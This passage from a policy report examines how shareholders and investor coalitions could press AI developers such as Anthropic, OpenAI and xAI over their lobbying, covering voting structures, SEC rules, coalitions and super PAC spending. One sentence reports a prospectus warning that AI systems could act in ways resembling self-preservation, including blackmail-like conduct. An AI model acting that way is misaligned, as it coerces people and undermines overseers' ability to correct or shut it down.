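An analyst can calculate outside shareholders' support for a proposal more exactly at Anthropic than at Meta, because Anthropic's prospectus fixes the LLC's share at 50.1% and lists the founders' other holdings. A campaigner could truthfully say that a proposal reported at 31% had won four-fifths of the outside vote.

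The SEC's resubmission thresholds don't reflect this distinction. A proposal at Anthropic would need the support of about 13% of outside shares to return after one vote and 39% after two. After three or more votes it would need 65%, which is more than the proposal for a climate lobbying report at Chevron received when it passed in 2020. Each figure is the SEC's threshold divided by the outsiders' 38.7%, and lower turnout would raise them all. A proposal with solid but not exceptional support would probably be excluded from the ballot after its third vote.

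### If the founders disagree

The fourth row of the table describes an unusual clause in Anthropic's rules. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, Founder LLC generally has to cast its votes in the same proportions as the Class A holders cast theirs, provided that enough Class A votes are present to make a quorum. Lichtenberg, Libnanews and The Legal 500 all describe the rule, as does Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The sum then becomes:

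(0.80 × 49.9%) + (0.80 × 50.1%) = 80%

The special share has no effect in this case, and the proposal passes as it would at a company with one class of stock. The lawyer writing for The Legal 500 had not thought of giving the tie-break to the public and expects a proxy adviser to ask about it first.

Deadlocks are likely to be rare because seven founders voting yes or no always produce a majority. For the clause to apply to a lobbying resolution, one founder would have to abstain or leave, and the other six would have to split three to three. In a three-three split with one abstention, the founders' own Class A shares would roughly cancel out, and 80% support among outside investors would become about 74% overall. A bare majority of outside investors would be enough to pass the resolution.

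A campaigner at Anthropic therefore has to address both the founders and the outside shareholders. Four of the seven founders could pass the resolution against the wishes of every other investor, and outside support counts only if the founders are split. But the founders include the chief executive, the president, the chief science officer and the head of the Anthropic Institute. If four of them wanted a public review of the company's lobbying, they could ask for one internally. The resolution would help mainly if some founders were undecided and a high outside vote gave them a reason to abstain.

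### The earliest proposal

Under today's holding periods, an investor who buys at the listing can file a shareholder proposal from 19 November 2027 with $25,000 of shares (225 shares at the opening price of $111.50), from November 2028 with $15,000 (135 shares) and from November 2029 with $2,000 (18 shares).

The 2027 date leaves little time to file for the 2028 annual meeting. Proposals are normally due 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. If Anthropic sends out its proxy statement in mid-April, as many American companies do, the deadline falls in mid-December, and someone who bought shares on the first day of trading has about four weeks to file. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then, so investors could lose the federal right to file at Anthropic just as the first public shareholders qualify for it.

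Early investors and employees who held voting shares before the listing might be able to file sooner. The rule measures how long an investor has owned voting shares, so they could argue that those earlier years count. Amazon and Google cannot make that argument, however large their stakes, because their Class N shares do not vote on proposals and a person must own stock entitled to vote on a proposal to file one.

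### OpenAI has shareholders but no ballot

OpenAI confidentially submitted draft listing documents to the SEC in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. By September it had delayed the listing and was seeking $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, as Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) reported. SEC staff comment on a confidential draft, but the public sees it only if the company goes ahead with the listing.

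The federal proxy rules apply to companies that have registered their shares with the SEC, which a company must do when it lists or when it has a very large number of shareholders of record. OpenAI has not listed or registered its shares, so it does not have to send all its investors a proxy statement in which an outsider could place a proposal. OpenAI's investors also do not choose its directors, because the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. Delaware law gives shareholders votes on some major transactions, such as mergers, and large investors can negotiate further rights by contract. Only the parties can enforce those contracts, and outsiders usually cannot read them.

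A private investor could still ask for a lobbying report as a condition of investing. A fund supplying part of the $30 billion would have more direct influence than BNP Paribas had at Chevron, because OpenAI would want its money and Chevron did not need BNP Paribas's. But that influence mostly ends when the deal closes, and a fund that insists on unusual conditions can lose its place to one that does not. The negotiation is also private, whereas a shareholder resolution gets its force from a published vote count.

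The largest private backers of AI developers are also poorly placed to question the developers' lobbying. While the SEC was reviewing Anthropic's prospectus, the company signed agreements to sell $30 billion of notes to Google and $42 billion to the chipmaker Broadcom, according to The Legal 500. Google competes with Anthropic, sells it computing power and has lobbied for the preemption that Anthropic opposed. Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI, as an investor that sells its own AI products and has its own interest in what Congress decides. Such investors may have good commercial reasons to question a developer's spending, but they have much less reason to ask whether its lobbying is consistent with its warnings.

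OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public, and investors have more influence over voting terms before a listing than after it. A pension fund that wants an effective vote on advisory proposals would therefore do better to ask for it while the banks are still looking for buyers.

### xAI inside SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, has two classes of voting stock, which give him "significant voting power", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Wang and colleagues contrast its listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread control among seven people. A campaigner can at least hope that Anthropic's founders will disagree with each other, whereas at SpaceX the only person to persuade is Musk, who also runs the company.

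Even if all SpaceX shares carried equal votes, a resolution about AI lobbying would be awkward. Shortly before the listing, ArcaMax described xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, as a part of SpaceX, so the shareholders voting on its AI lobbying will include many who bought the stock for the satellite launches and internet service. SpaceX also lobbies on launch licences, radio spectrum and defence contracts, so the AI material could be hard to find in a general lobbying report. An investor would need to ask specifically about AI, as BNP Paribas asked Chevron about climate.

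SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, which matters more now that the SEC wants to leave shareholder proposals to state law. A 2025 Texas statute lets listed companies with headquarters in the state adopt much stricter conditions for these proposals in their governing documents. Under those conditions, a shareholder must own at least $1 million of voting stock or 3% of the voting shares, must have held it for six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Another 2025 Texas law lets companies stop shareholders from suing directors on the company's behalf unless they own a chosen stake of up to 3%, which is $30 billion at a company worth $1 trillion.

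While Rule 14a-8 remains, investors can argue that the federal thresholds take priority over the Texas ones. Without it, the Texas conditions would apply at any company that had adopted them. A religious order or a small campaign fund with $25,000 of shares could file a proposal at Anthropic under the present federal rule, but it could not meet a $1 million threshold, and writing to holders of two-thirds of the votes would cost more than its investment. At SpaceX, Musk's votes would defeat most proposals anyway, but the Texas conditions would also keep many from reaching a vote.

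### The argument for insulating developers

The case for founder control is that safety may be expensive, and investors with enough votes could replace directors who put it first. Anthropic expects to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing in the coming years, according to Nairametrics. If its researchers found that a new model was dangerous and the company held it back for six months, many of the bills would still be due, and investors who had paid a price based on rapid growth would have an obvious reason to favour directors who promised to release it. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at their expense, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports. That promise is easier to believe if those investors cannot replace the people who made it.

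On lobbying, too, shareholders interested only in profit might well want Anthropic to join its competitors in supporting federal preemption. Rule 14a-8 does not reserve resolutions for people who want stricter regulation, so an investor could file a proposal asking why the company supports laws that raise its costs. With an ordinary share structure, that proposal might pass, and Anthropic, whose lobbying comes closest to its warnings among large American developers, would face pressure to lobby less in line with them.

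Missions have also lost to investors before. Fried and Reiter, two legal scholars at Harvard, studied companies that gave someone the power to override investors for the sake of a mission. Fortune (2026) summarised three such companies as one spectacular failure, one that had "already melted down once", and Anthropic. The first was the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which accused its parent company, Unilever, of dismissing its chief executive over the brand's political activism. The second was OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and took him back within days. Anthropic's founders' share postdates Fried and Reiter's paper and partly responds to the problem. If the trust and ordinary investors ever disagreed, the investors would have no majority to resist with.

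But most of this argument concerns binding decisions, such as electing directors, approving a merger or changing the company's charter. If Anthropic's public shareholders passed an advisory resolution on lobbying, the founders could decline to follow it and keep the same safety policy, directors and lobbying. The resolution's only purpose is to make them explain why. Using 50.1% of the vote to defeat a request for information therefore spares the company embarrassment but does little to protect its safety decisions.

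The trust weakens the argument further because it already chooses most of the board, so outside investors could not replace the majority that oversees safety even if Class F did not exist. Anthropic's first draft relied on the trust alone. The founders' share adds control over the remaining seats, major transactions and shareholder proposals. The first two may be worth protecting. For advisory proposals, Anthropic's own documents already contain a better rule, which makes Founder LLC copy the Class A vote when the founders cannot agree. If the company applied that rule to every advisory proposal, the founders would keep all their binding power, and the published result would show what investors thought.

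Anthropic could object that a majority vote against the founders would still weaken them. Journalists would report it, customers might ask about it, and investors hostile to regulation could use it as easily as those in favour. The damage would be greatest for a developer that lobbies for unpopular safety rules. But a company that asks the public to trust its judgement on catastrophic risk is in a weak position to argue that fairly counting votes on a lobbying report is too dangerous. Meta's experience with child safety also shows that founders who can't be outvoted can be wrong for years about problems their shareholders have noticed.

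Investors are unlikely to stop companies from adopting multi-class share structures by refusing to buy. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with several classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand control more easily, so the figures do not prove that control improves performance, but they do explain why fund managers who dislike these structures buy the shares anyway.

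### What a listing adds without votes

Anthropic's prospectus disclosed much that investors and campaigners could previously only guess. In the first half of 2026 the company had revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72.4 billion of the net loss was an accounting change in the value of notes and similar instruments. Outlook India reports that Anthropic also told investors its systems could behave in ways resembling self-preservation, including conduct like blackmail in certain circumstances, and that AI-assisted research could advance capabilities faster than the company can build safety measures.

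Those warnings are useful for measuring the say-do gap. Companies can dismiss a chief executive's interview as personal opinion, as Google might with Legg's remark about regulation. A risk factor in a prospectus is the company's own formal statement, for which it can face legal liability, and Anthropic will have to update such warnings in its annual reports. A researcher can compare Anthropic's warning that capabilities may outrun safety measures with its position on a bill requiring safety tests. SpaceX's filings allow the same comparison. OpenAI's draft presumably contains similar warnings, but it is confidential, so outsiders cannot yet make the comparison.

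The SEC's staff also review a company's claims, mainly looking for those that could mislead buyers of its shares. The Legal 500's lawyer found that Anthropic's first draft contained the phrase "The fastest enterprise adoption of any technology in history" and the public draft did not. He attributes such deletions to the staff's comments. The staff do not check whether a company's lobbying agrees with its safety commitments. US securities rules also do not generally require a listed company to name the trade associations it pays, and Chevron published its list voluntarily.

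Nasdaq requires ordinary listed companies to have an independent nominating and governance committee, but Anthropic is exempt because it is a controlled company. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to place Daniela Amodei, its president and a member of Founder LLC, on that committee. At many large companies, the same committee reviews political spending. If an investor asked Anthropic's board to examine the company's lobbying, an executive and founder could be among those examining it.

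Still, a listed company must hold annual meetings under the federal proxy rules and publish the votes for and against each item within days. While Rule 14a-8 lasts, anyone can therefore calculate how much outside support a losing resolution at Anthropic received. Listing also makes it easier for shareholders to sue under Delaware law if they believe that the directors of a public benefit corporation have failed to balance profit against its stated purpose. They need 2% of the shares if the company is private, but only $2 million of stock if it is listed. With Anthropic valued at about $2 trillion, 2% would be $40 billion, more than almost any pension fund could commit to one company, while many could hold $2 million.

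## Investor coalitions and the interests of investors who own the whole market

A pension fund can press a company without waiting for an annual meeting or a place on the ballot, by writing to the chairman, asking to meet and bringing other funds along. Anthropic's founders can together decide almost any shareholder vote, and OpenAI has no public shareholders to hold one, so this kind of pressure may look more promising at AI developers. But it works only if investors want the company to lobby differently and the company has some reason to listen.

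### What Climate Action 100+ asked for

CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, founded Climate Action 100+ in 2017, according to Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026). Members agree to press the companies on the coalition's list of the world's largest greenhouse gas emitters. The coalition appoints lead investors to pursue its aims at each company, and they may file shareholder proposals. By October 2025 it had over 600 members and 164 companies on its list, according to Climate Action 100+ (2025).

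Members asked these companies to cut emissions, improve their boards' oversight of climate risk and disclose more. In June 2023 the coalition then asked companies that had described their risks to carry out plans for reducing them. The coalition's benchmark for comparing companies also includes an indicator of how well they disclose their climate lobbying, as Trellis reported.

Investors set out their demands on lobbying in more detail when they launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying in March 2022. Its 14 points work on a "comply or explain" basis, so a company that doesn't meet a point gives its reasons (Dawson, *Global standard on responsible climate lobbying launches*). More than 220 institutional investors commented on drafts, and the supporters approached carmakers first, according to ESG Investor's *Investors Demand Climate Lobbying Transparency*. The supporters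 warned that companies that failed to act could face shareholder resolutions. Jessop (2022), in *Investors launch global standard for corporate climate lobbying*, put the assets behind the standard at $130 trillion. That total includes all assets managed by members of the supporting investor networks, many of whom may never have raised lobbying with a company.

The coalition reported that by February 2024, 77% of the companies on its list had pledged to reach net zero emissions by 2050 or earlier, and 93% had a board committee overseeing climate risk (Climate Action 100+, 2024). A pledge, however, is about the easiest thing for a company to give. The campaign group ShareAction accused the coalition of failing to get meaningful progress from the biggest emitters, as Holder reported in *Climate Action 100+*.

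### Why the largest managers left

In February 2024 the fund arms of JPMorgan and State Street left the coalition, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international arm. These decisions removed nearly $14 trillion from the coalition's combined assets (Jessop and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, State Street Quit Climate Group, BlackRock Steps Back*). The bond manager PIMCO also left, and Vanguard had never joined.

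State Street said the 2023 strategy conflicted with its independence because it called on members to engage with policymakers and on some of them to publish details of their talks with companies. JPMorgan said it had built up its own team for dealing with companies. Kerber and Prentice report in *La SEC américaine ne poursuivra pas les principaux fonds* that BlackRock cited legal considerations. None of them blamed politics, but Republicans in the House of Representatives had opened an antitrust investigation in 2022 and accused some of the groups involved of acting like a "cartel". State attorneys general had also questioned most of the largest American managers about possible unlawful coordination. State Street's complaint was specific enough to be sincere, but a manager under investigation for acting with its competitors also had a reason to say that it acted alone.

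In October 2026 the SEC made it riskier for investors to pressure companies together. American law requires anyone who controls more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report the holding. Fund managers that do not seek to influence control of the company may use a short form, and others must file a longer one. Investors who agree to act together count as a single holder, so four funds with 1.5% each that agreed on how to vote would have to report a joint 6%, although none would have to report alone.

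The SEC's report dealt with the campaign that replaced three ExxonMobil directors in 2021. The agency brought no charges, and a report of this kind makes no finding that anyone broke the law. But it said that a coalition may create an implied agreement if it draws members' attention to particular votes and pressures those who vote differently, even when members have formally denied acting together. According to ISS-Corporate's *Climate Action 100+*, the coalition of that name gives no voting recommendations. The SEC, however, said that the coalition identified important proposals and encouraged members to vote for them, and that several members helped plan the replacement of ExxonMobil's directors. A lawyer for Ceres, which coordinates the coalition in North America, replied that each investor decides its own votes.

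The SEC says its analysis covers any similar organisation, so it would apply to a coalition on AI. A joint letter asking Alphabet to report on its lobbying would probably cause little trouble. The risk begins when the same investors coordinate their votes or threaten directors, and companies answered such letters in large part because investors might do so. According to 2025 guidance from SEC staff, even an investor acting alone may lose the right to file the short form if it supports directors only on condition that the company adopts its recommendations. Mika Morse, a former SEC adviser on climate risk, said in Inside Climate News's *Trump's SEC is threatening big investors that pushed ExxonMobil on climate risk* (2026) that investors were "feeling really inhibited" by the fear of investigation.

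### The sum for an investor who owns everything

When a pension fund asks an oil company to accept costly rules, apparently against the fund's own investment, the usual defence is that the fund is a universal owner. A universal owner has holdings across the whole market, so it bears the damage one company does to others. Norway's sovereign wealth fund comes close, owning on average about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies.

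An investor who owns 1% of every company can lose money when one of them lobbies successfully for weak rules. If the lobbying adds $100 billion to that firm's value but the resulting damage costs the other companies $150 billion, the investor gains $1 billion and loses $1.5 billion, a net loss of $500 million. A founder whose whole fortune is a 10% stake in the firm gains $10 billion. So even if both care only about money, they want opposite things from the firm's lobbyists.

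Investors have made this argument themselves. After the 2024 departures from Climate Action 100+, remaining members with about $4.6 trillion said that their climate work served their economic interests as "long-term and diversified stewards of capital", according to Chief Investment Officer's *Institutional Investors Reaffirm Support for Climate Action 100+ Following Departures*. According to Sullivan and colleagues, lobbying that delays climate policy exposes a portfolio to weather damage and to the risk that governments act late and abruptly. Late and abrupt regulation is a plausible risk for AI too, since a serious accident could lead to a harsher law than the one a developer had lobbied against.

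But not every harm lowers the value of a portfolio. If listed companies bore only $60 billion of the damage, and households and governments bore the remaining $90 billion, the investor would gain $400 million from the weak rules. Many of the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and deepfakes, fall largely on people rather than on listed companies. A universal owner that cares only about returns would have little reason to object to them.

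Firms like BlackRock invest other people's money, so the gains from good behaviour also go mostly to their clients. An index fund manager might charge 0.05% a year. If it saved its clients the whole $500 million, its own fees would rise by $250,000 a year, too little to justify risking an investigation by a state attorney general. This helps to explain why some of the largest managers left Climate Action 100+ while public pension funds such as CalSTRS stayed.

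### The same sum with AI companies in it

An investor who owns the whole market also owns the companies that supply AI developers. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, passed $5 trillion in market value in October 2025, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). That was more than all the listed American oil and gas companies put together. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet rent out computing power to developers and own stakes in them as well. If weak rules speed up AI development, some of the benefit goes to these suppliers, and the investor's sum can change sign, as these invented figures in billions of dollars show:

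| Case | Developer | Chip and cloud companies | Other listed companies | Investor with 1% of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | +100 | 0 | −150 | −0.5 |
| Suppliers gain too | +100 | +80 | −150 | +0.3 |
| Suppliers gain, damage is greater | +100 | +80 | −400 | −2.2 |

Climate investors faced a milder version of this conflict. Urgewald's *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026) documents thousands of institutional investors that still hold coal, oil and gas companies, but those companies make up a much smaller part of the market than the technology giants do. Banks, retailers and manufacturers that use AI would also gain if weak rules made it cheaper or better, which reduces the losses in the fourth column. Both facts are reasons to doubt that universal owners would support strict limits on AI development. They matter less for a law that requires developers to publish safety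 plans, because such a law would hardly change how many chips developers buy.

A catastrophe would destroy the developer along with everyone else. This gives its shareholders a reason to want safety that Chevron's never had, since a flood in Bangladesh does not destroy Chevron. But the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its concentrated owners have less financial reason to prevent a catastrophe than diversified owners, who would lose their other holdings too.

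Suppose weak rules are worth $100 billion to a developer valued at $2 trillion, but raise the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the developer and $50 trillion of other companies. Investors who own only the developer lose on average only if the added chance is above 5%, because 5% of $2 trillion is $100 billion. A universal owner with 1% of all these companies gains $1 billion from the weak rules and has $520 billion to lose, so it loses on average if the added chance is above about 0.2%. If the added chance is between 0.2% and 5%, the universal owner has a financial interest in pressing the developer to lobby for stronger rules, and investors who own only the developer have an interest in resisting.

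Human extinction would make these sums meaningless. A founder who believed it likely would have as much reason to prevent it as any pension fund, so they would disagree only about how likely it was. Investors would struggle to win that argument. Climate investors could cite decades of temperature records and insurance claims, but no fund manager can show that a particular AI bill changes the risk of catastrophe by 0.2% rather than 0.02%. The universal owner argument is therefore strongest for large disasters short of extinction, such as a cyberattack that shuts down banks or power grids, where the developer survives or loses far less than everyone else.

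### Whether the danger comes from the core product

The objection that AI risk comes from the core product assumes that polluters can clean up and keep selling the same thing. Utilities can, because their customers get the same electricity from a wind turbine as from a coal plant. Airlines can sell the same seat on a plane that burns cleaner fuel, although such fuel is scarce and costs more. Oil producers such as Shell and BP cannot clean up without changing what they sell.

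Investor coalitions can evidently get companies to disclose their lobbying even when the companies' core product is the problem. In 2022, Clare Richards of the Church of England Pensions Board told ESG Investor that several energy, mining and utility companies had already published repeated annual disclosures about their lobbying, while Ford, GM, Toyota and Volvo had taken their first steps only in 2021. If the core product were the main obstacle, carmakers should have been easier to move than oil companies, because they can sell electric cars. Disclosure did not end the lobbying, however. The research group InfluenceMap found that gas companies including Shell and BP had lobbied effectively to have gas included in the EU's list of sustainable investments.

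How much an AI developer would give up depends on the rule. California's SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they can keep selling the same models. In this respect they resemble utilities, but they don't need to build new power stations. A developer would give up more under a law that barred it from releasing a model until the model passed safety tests, because it would lose months of sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. SB 1047, the bill that Anthropic helped to soften, went part of the way toward such a law. It would have forbidden the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

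A cap on the computing power used in training would be the closest equivalent to a limit on oil production. Even under a cap, a developer could keep selling its existing models, and it would not fall behind competitors that obeyed the same cap. Most laws that American developers have lobbied over so far fall well short of a cap. The core-product objection is a good reason to expect developers to fight a cap, but a weak reason for them to oppose publishing safety plans or to refuse an investor's request for a lobbying report.

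Some companies that investors contacted about AI ethics, including chipmakers, replied that they did not need to make commitments on AI because AI systems for end users were not a core part of their business.

### An investor coalition on AI

Those replies went to the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI, the nearest existing equivalent of Climate Action 100+. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies, set it up in 2022. That September, 32 investors managing $6.9 trillion began approaching 44 technology companies. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. The Alliance also began assessing companies for Climate Action 100+ in 2026, according to Climate Action 100+ (2026).

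The coalition first asked companies to publish principles for ethical AI. Within a year and a half, 19 of the 44 companies did so for the first time. Since 2024 it has also asked who on the board is responsible for AI, how companies put their principles into practice, and whether they assess AI's effects on human rights. None of its published questions is about lobbying, though the coalition's members, including Fidelity International and Amundi, could add one without changing how they work.

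Some companies told the Alliance privately that investors' interest had prompted or hastened their principles. That is better evidence than the 19 alone, because many companies were turning to AI in those years and had other reasons to publish something. Of the 100 technology companies the Alliance first assessed in 2020, 15 had principles in 2021 and 30 by early 2023, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT. The Alliance calls principles a "safe" disclosure. As the number of companies with principles grew, the share of those principles that mentioned human rights fell from 60% to 53%.

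The coalition did worst with the companies that matter most here. It reports that 52 of 76 companies responded, including those that only acknowledged a message, and that 31 agreed to a meeting. Alphabet and Amazon are among the 52, but the Alliance says Microsoft was the only large American cloud company to go beyond a cursory reply. Microsoft gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer. The final tally lists Meta, Nvidia and Apple as not having responded to investors. The companies that answered only the Alliance's researchers had about twice the average revenue of those that answered only investors. Companies with very large profits have little to fear from an investor letter, and Meta's founder also holds most of its votes.

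Microsoft also provides the most useful precedent for a request about lobbying. After a group of shareholders argued that its work for government agencies contradicted its own policies, Microsoft hired the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the work's effects on human rights and published the findings. Investors could ask for a similar outside review of whether a company's lobbying matches its statements about AI risk. Using an outside reviewer matters because Chevron reviewed its own lobbying in 2021 and found little to correct.

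For companies that ignore it, the Alliance recommends shareholder resolutions, direct approaches to boards and public lists of non-responders. It also suggests that investors and campaign groups work in parallel rather than coordinate formally, which could backfire while regulators are hostile to collective pressure. The coalition did not target OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The Alliance says investors in public companies have no direct influence over AI start-ups and could at best advise others with better access.

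### The funders of private developers

Anthropic and xAI's parent have since listed, so the funders with better access now matter most at OpenAI. Venture capital funds usually aim to sell their stakes within about ten years and make most of their profits from a few very successful companies, so they are nearly the opposite of a universal owner. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in OpenAI and xAI, also helped launch a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

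Sovereign wealth funds are more diversified and can wait longer for returns. But the funds that invest most in private AI developers, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, belong to governments that want a large AI industry of their own. If a foreign state told an American company how to lobby Congress, it would cause a scandal, and the company might have to register as a foreign agent. Norway's fund has a stronger financial reason to care about the rest of the market, but its rules bar it from investing in most private companies.

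Amazon, Google and Microsoft have commercial reasons not to challenge lobbying by the AI developers they fund, and Amazon and Google hold their main stakes in Anthropic through shares that carry no vote on shareholder proposals. Investors in the three companies could still ask them to raise lobbying with those developers, but the coalition's record suggests that only Microsoft would discuss it. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, is among the companies that did not answer the coalition's investors.

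An ordinary lender has less reason than a shareholder to want weak rules. It receives its interest and principal however profitable the borrower becomes, so it gains little when weak rules raise the borrower's profits, and it may lose everything in a disaster. Loan agreements already require borrowers to report regularly on their finances, and a lender could add a yearly statement of the bills and trade associations the borrower had supported. But Anthropic's largest recent lenders, Google and Broadcom, also profit from AI development in other ways.

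Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a funder has asked for terms on lobbying. A company that goes public must file its material contracts with the SEC, including some funding agreements, though it may black out sensitive passages. Anyone can therefore check the filed contracts of Anthropic and SpaceX for lobbying terms, while OpenAI's agreements with its investors remain mostly private.

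## Reviews of trade association membership

A company can review the trade associations that lobby for it without holding a shareholder vote, so a private developer such as OpenAI could do this as easily as Chevron did. The review reveals more when more of the company's influence on lawmakers passes through those associations, as a lot of it did for oil companies. AI developers also use associations, but they have several other ways to influence lawmakers.

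### Shell's review of 19 associations

Late in 2018 Shell promised institutional investors that it would check whether its trade associations agreed with it on climate policy. In the review, published on 2 April 2019, it compared the climate positions of 19 key industry groups it belonged to with its own, which included support for the goals of the Paris Agreement. Offshore Technology reported that Shell found it was aligned with nine of the groups, had "some misalignment" with nine and had "material misalignment" with one, the refiners' association AFPM. Shell said it would not renew its AFPM membership for 2020, stayed in the other 18 groups, and adopted new principles for managing its memberships.

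Shell was the first oil major to announce it was leaving AFPM over climate policy, according to Kallanish Energy's *Citing differences, Shell walks away from U.S. refining lobby*. Gilblom (2019) pointed out in *Shell to Leave Oil Lobby Group Over Climate Policy Concerns* that most of its peers belonged to the same groups and faced similar pressure from shareholders. BP, which until then had only issued a disclaimer that its associations might hold different views, left AFPM the following year. Shell's example probably made that easier, although BP's investors were pressing it anyway.

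Shell disagreed to some degree with ten of the 19 groups and left one. The nine it kept included the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobby in Washington. Mulvey (2019), in *Shell Quitting Oil Lobby Puts BP, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil On Notice*, welcomed the departure but criticised Shell for staying in groups that she said were still spreading climate disinformation. Shell itself set the line between "some" and "material" misalignment, so it could keep the memberships it valued most. It also reviewed only its associations and not its own lobbyists, who could still ask for whatever Shell wanted.

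### Lobbyists and executives

AI developers' own lobbyists play a larger role than their trade associations. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, again outspending OpenAI, and spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI has been adding staff in the states, where most AI laws have passed. In September it hired Jessica Schumer, who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, to cover the Northeast, and a former Meta policy manager to cover the Southeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

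Federal law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying, but people can learn little from the total about what the lobbyists asked for. In autumn 2026 Anthropic turned its public policy framework into draft legislation and gave the text to a few congressional offices. Outsiders found out because someone leaked a version to the press. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates complained the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it.

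The dispute was partly about whether the draft matched Anthropic's public position. Since 2024, the company has held that Congress should override state AI safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that the draft overrode state laws without providing one. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states, and that the company would make the states' role clearer. A list of Anthropic's trade associations would not have revealed this disagreement.

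Executives also speak to officials directly, sometimes in meetings that few trade associations could arrange for a member. In September 2026 Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown discussed AI safety risks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety*. Earlier that summer Brown had led the negotiations that persuaded the government to lift export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models.

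### Super PACs and personal donations

The largest sums go through super PACs. Leading the Future began in August 2025, backed by about $100 million and supported by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (Fortune, 2025). It favors light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Brockman later told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans for a second gift of that size, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

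Anthropic supports the other side. It gave $20 million in each of February and July 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger AI safeguards and is part of a network with its own super PACs. Anthropic (2026) says that neither donation can be used to influence the election of any candidate. But the money helps the network's election work indirectly, since other donors no longer have to pay for the public education that Anthropic is funding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI regulation (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

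According to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used federal records to put the two networks' combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not much of a victory for lighter rules.

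After that the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost on 3 November. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, as Stan reported after the election, and intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may be right about elections, but the networks copied a crypto industry super PAC that built up a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent to defeat Bores might avoid sponsoring an AI bill without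 facing such a campaign.

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), OpenAI said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, had no employee-funded political committee, and did not direct Leading the Future. It also said that Brockman's support was personal and that no outside political group spoke for the company. A standard review of trade association membership would accept that account, because OpenAI does not belong to Leading the Future.

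Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the Leading the Future network. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors. He told Transformer that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project and that its "corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company gave any money. Leamer may have counted a donation from Brockman, OpenAI's president, as OpenAI's. That would clear OpenAI of secret funding, but it would also mean that Leamer, who runs part of the network, did not distinguish between the company and its president.

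### When an association opposes a bill its member supports

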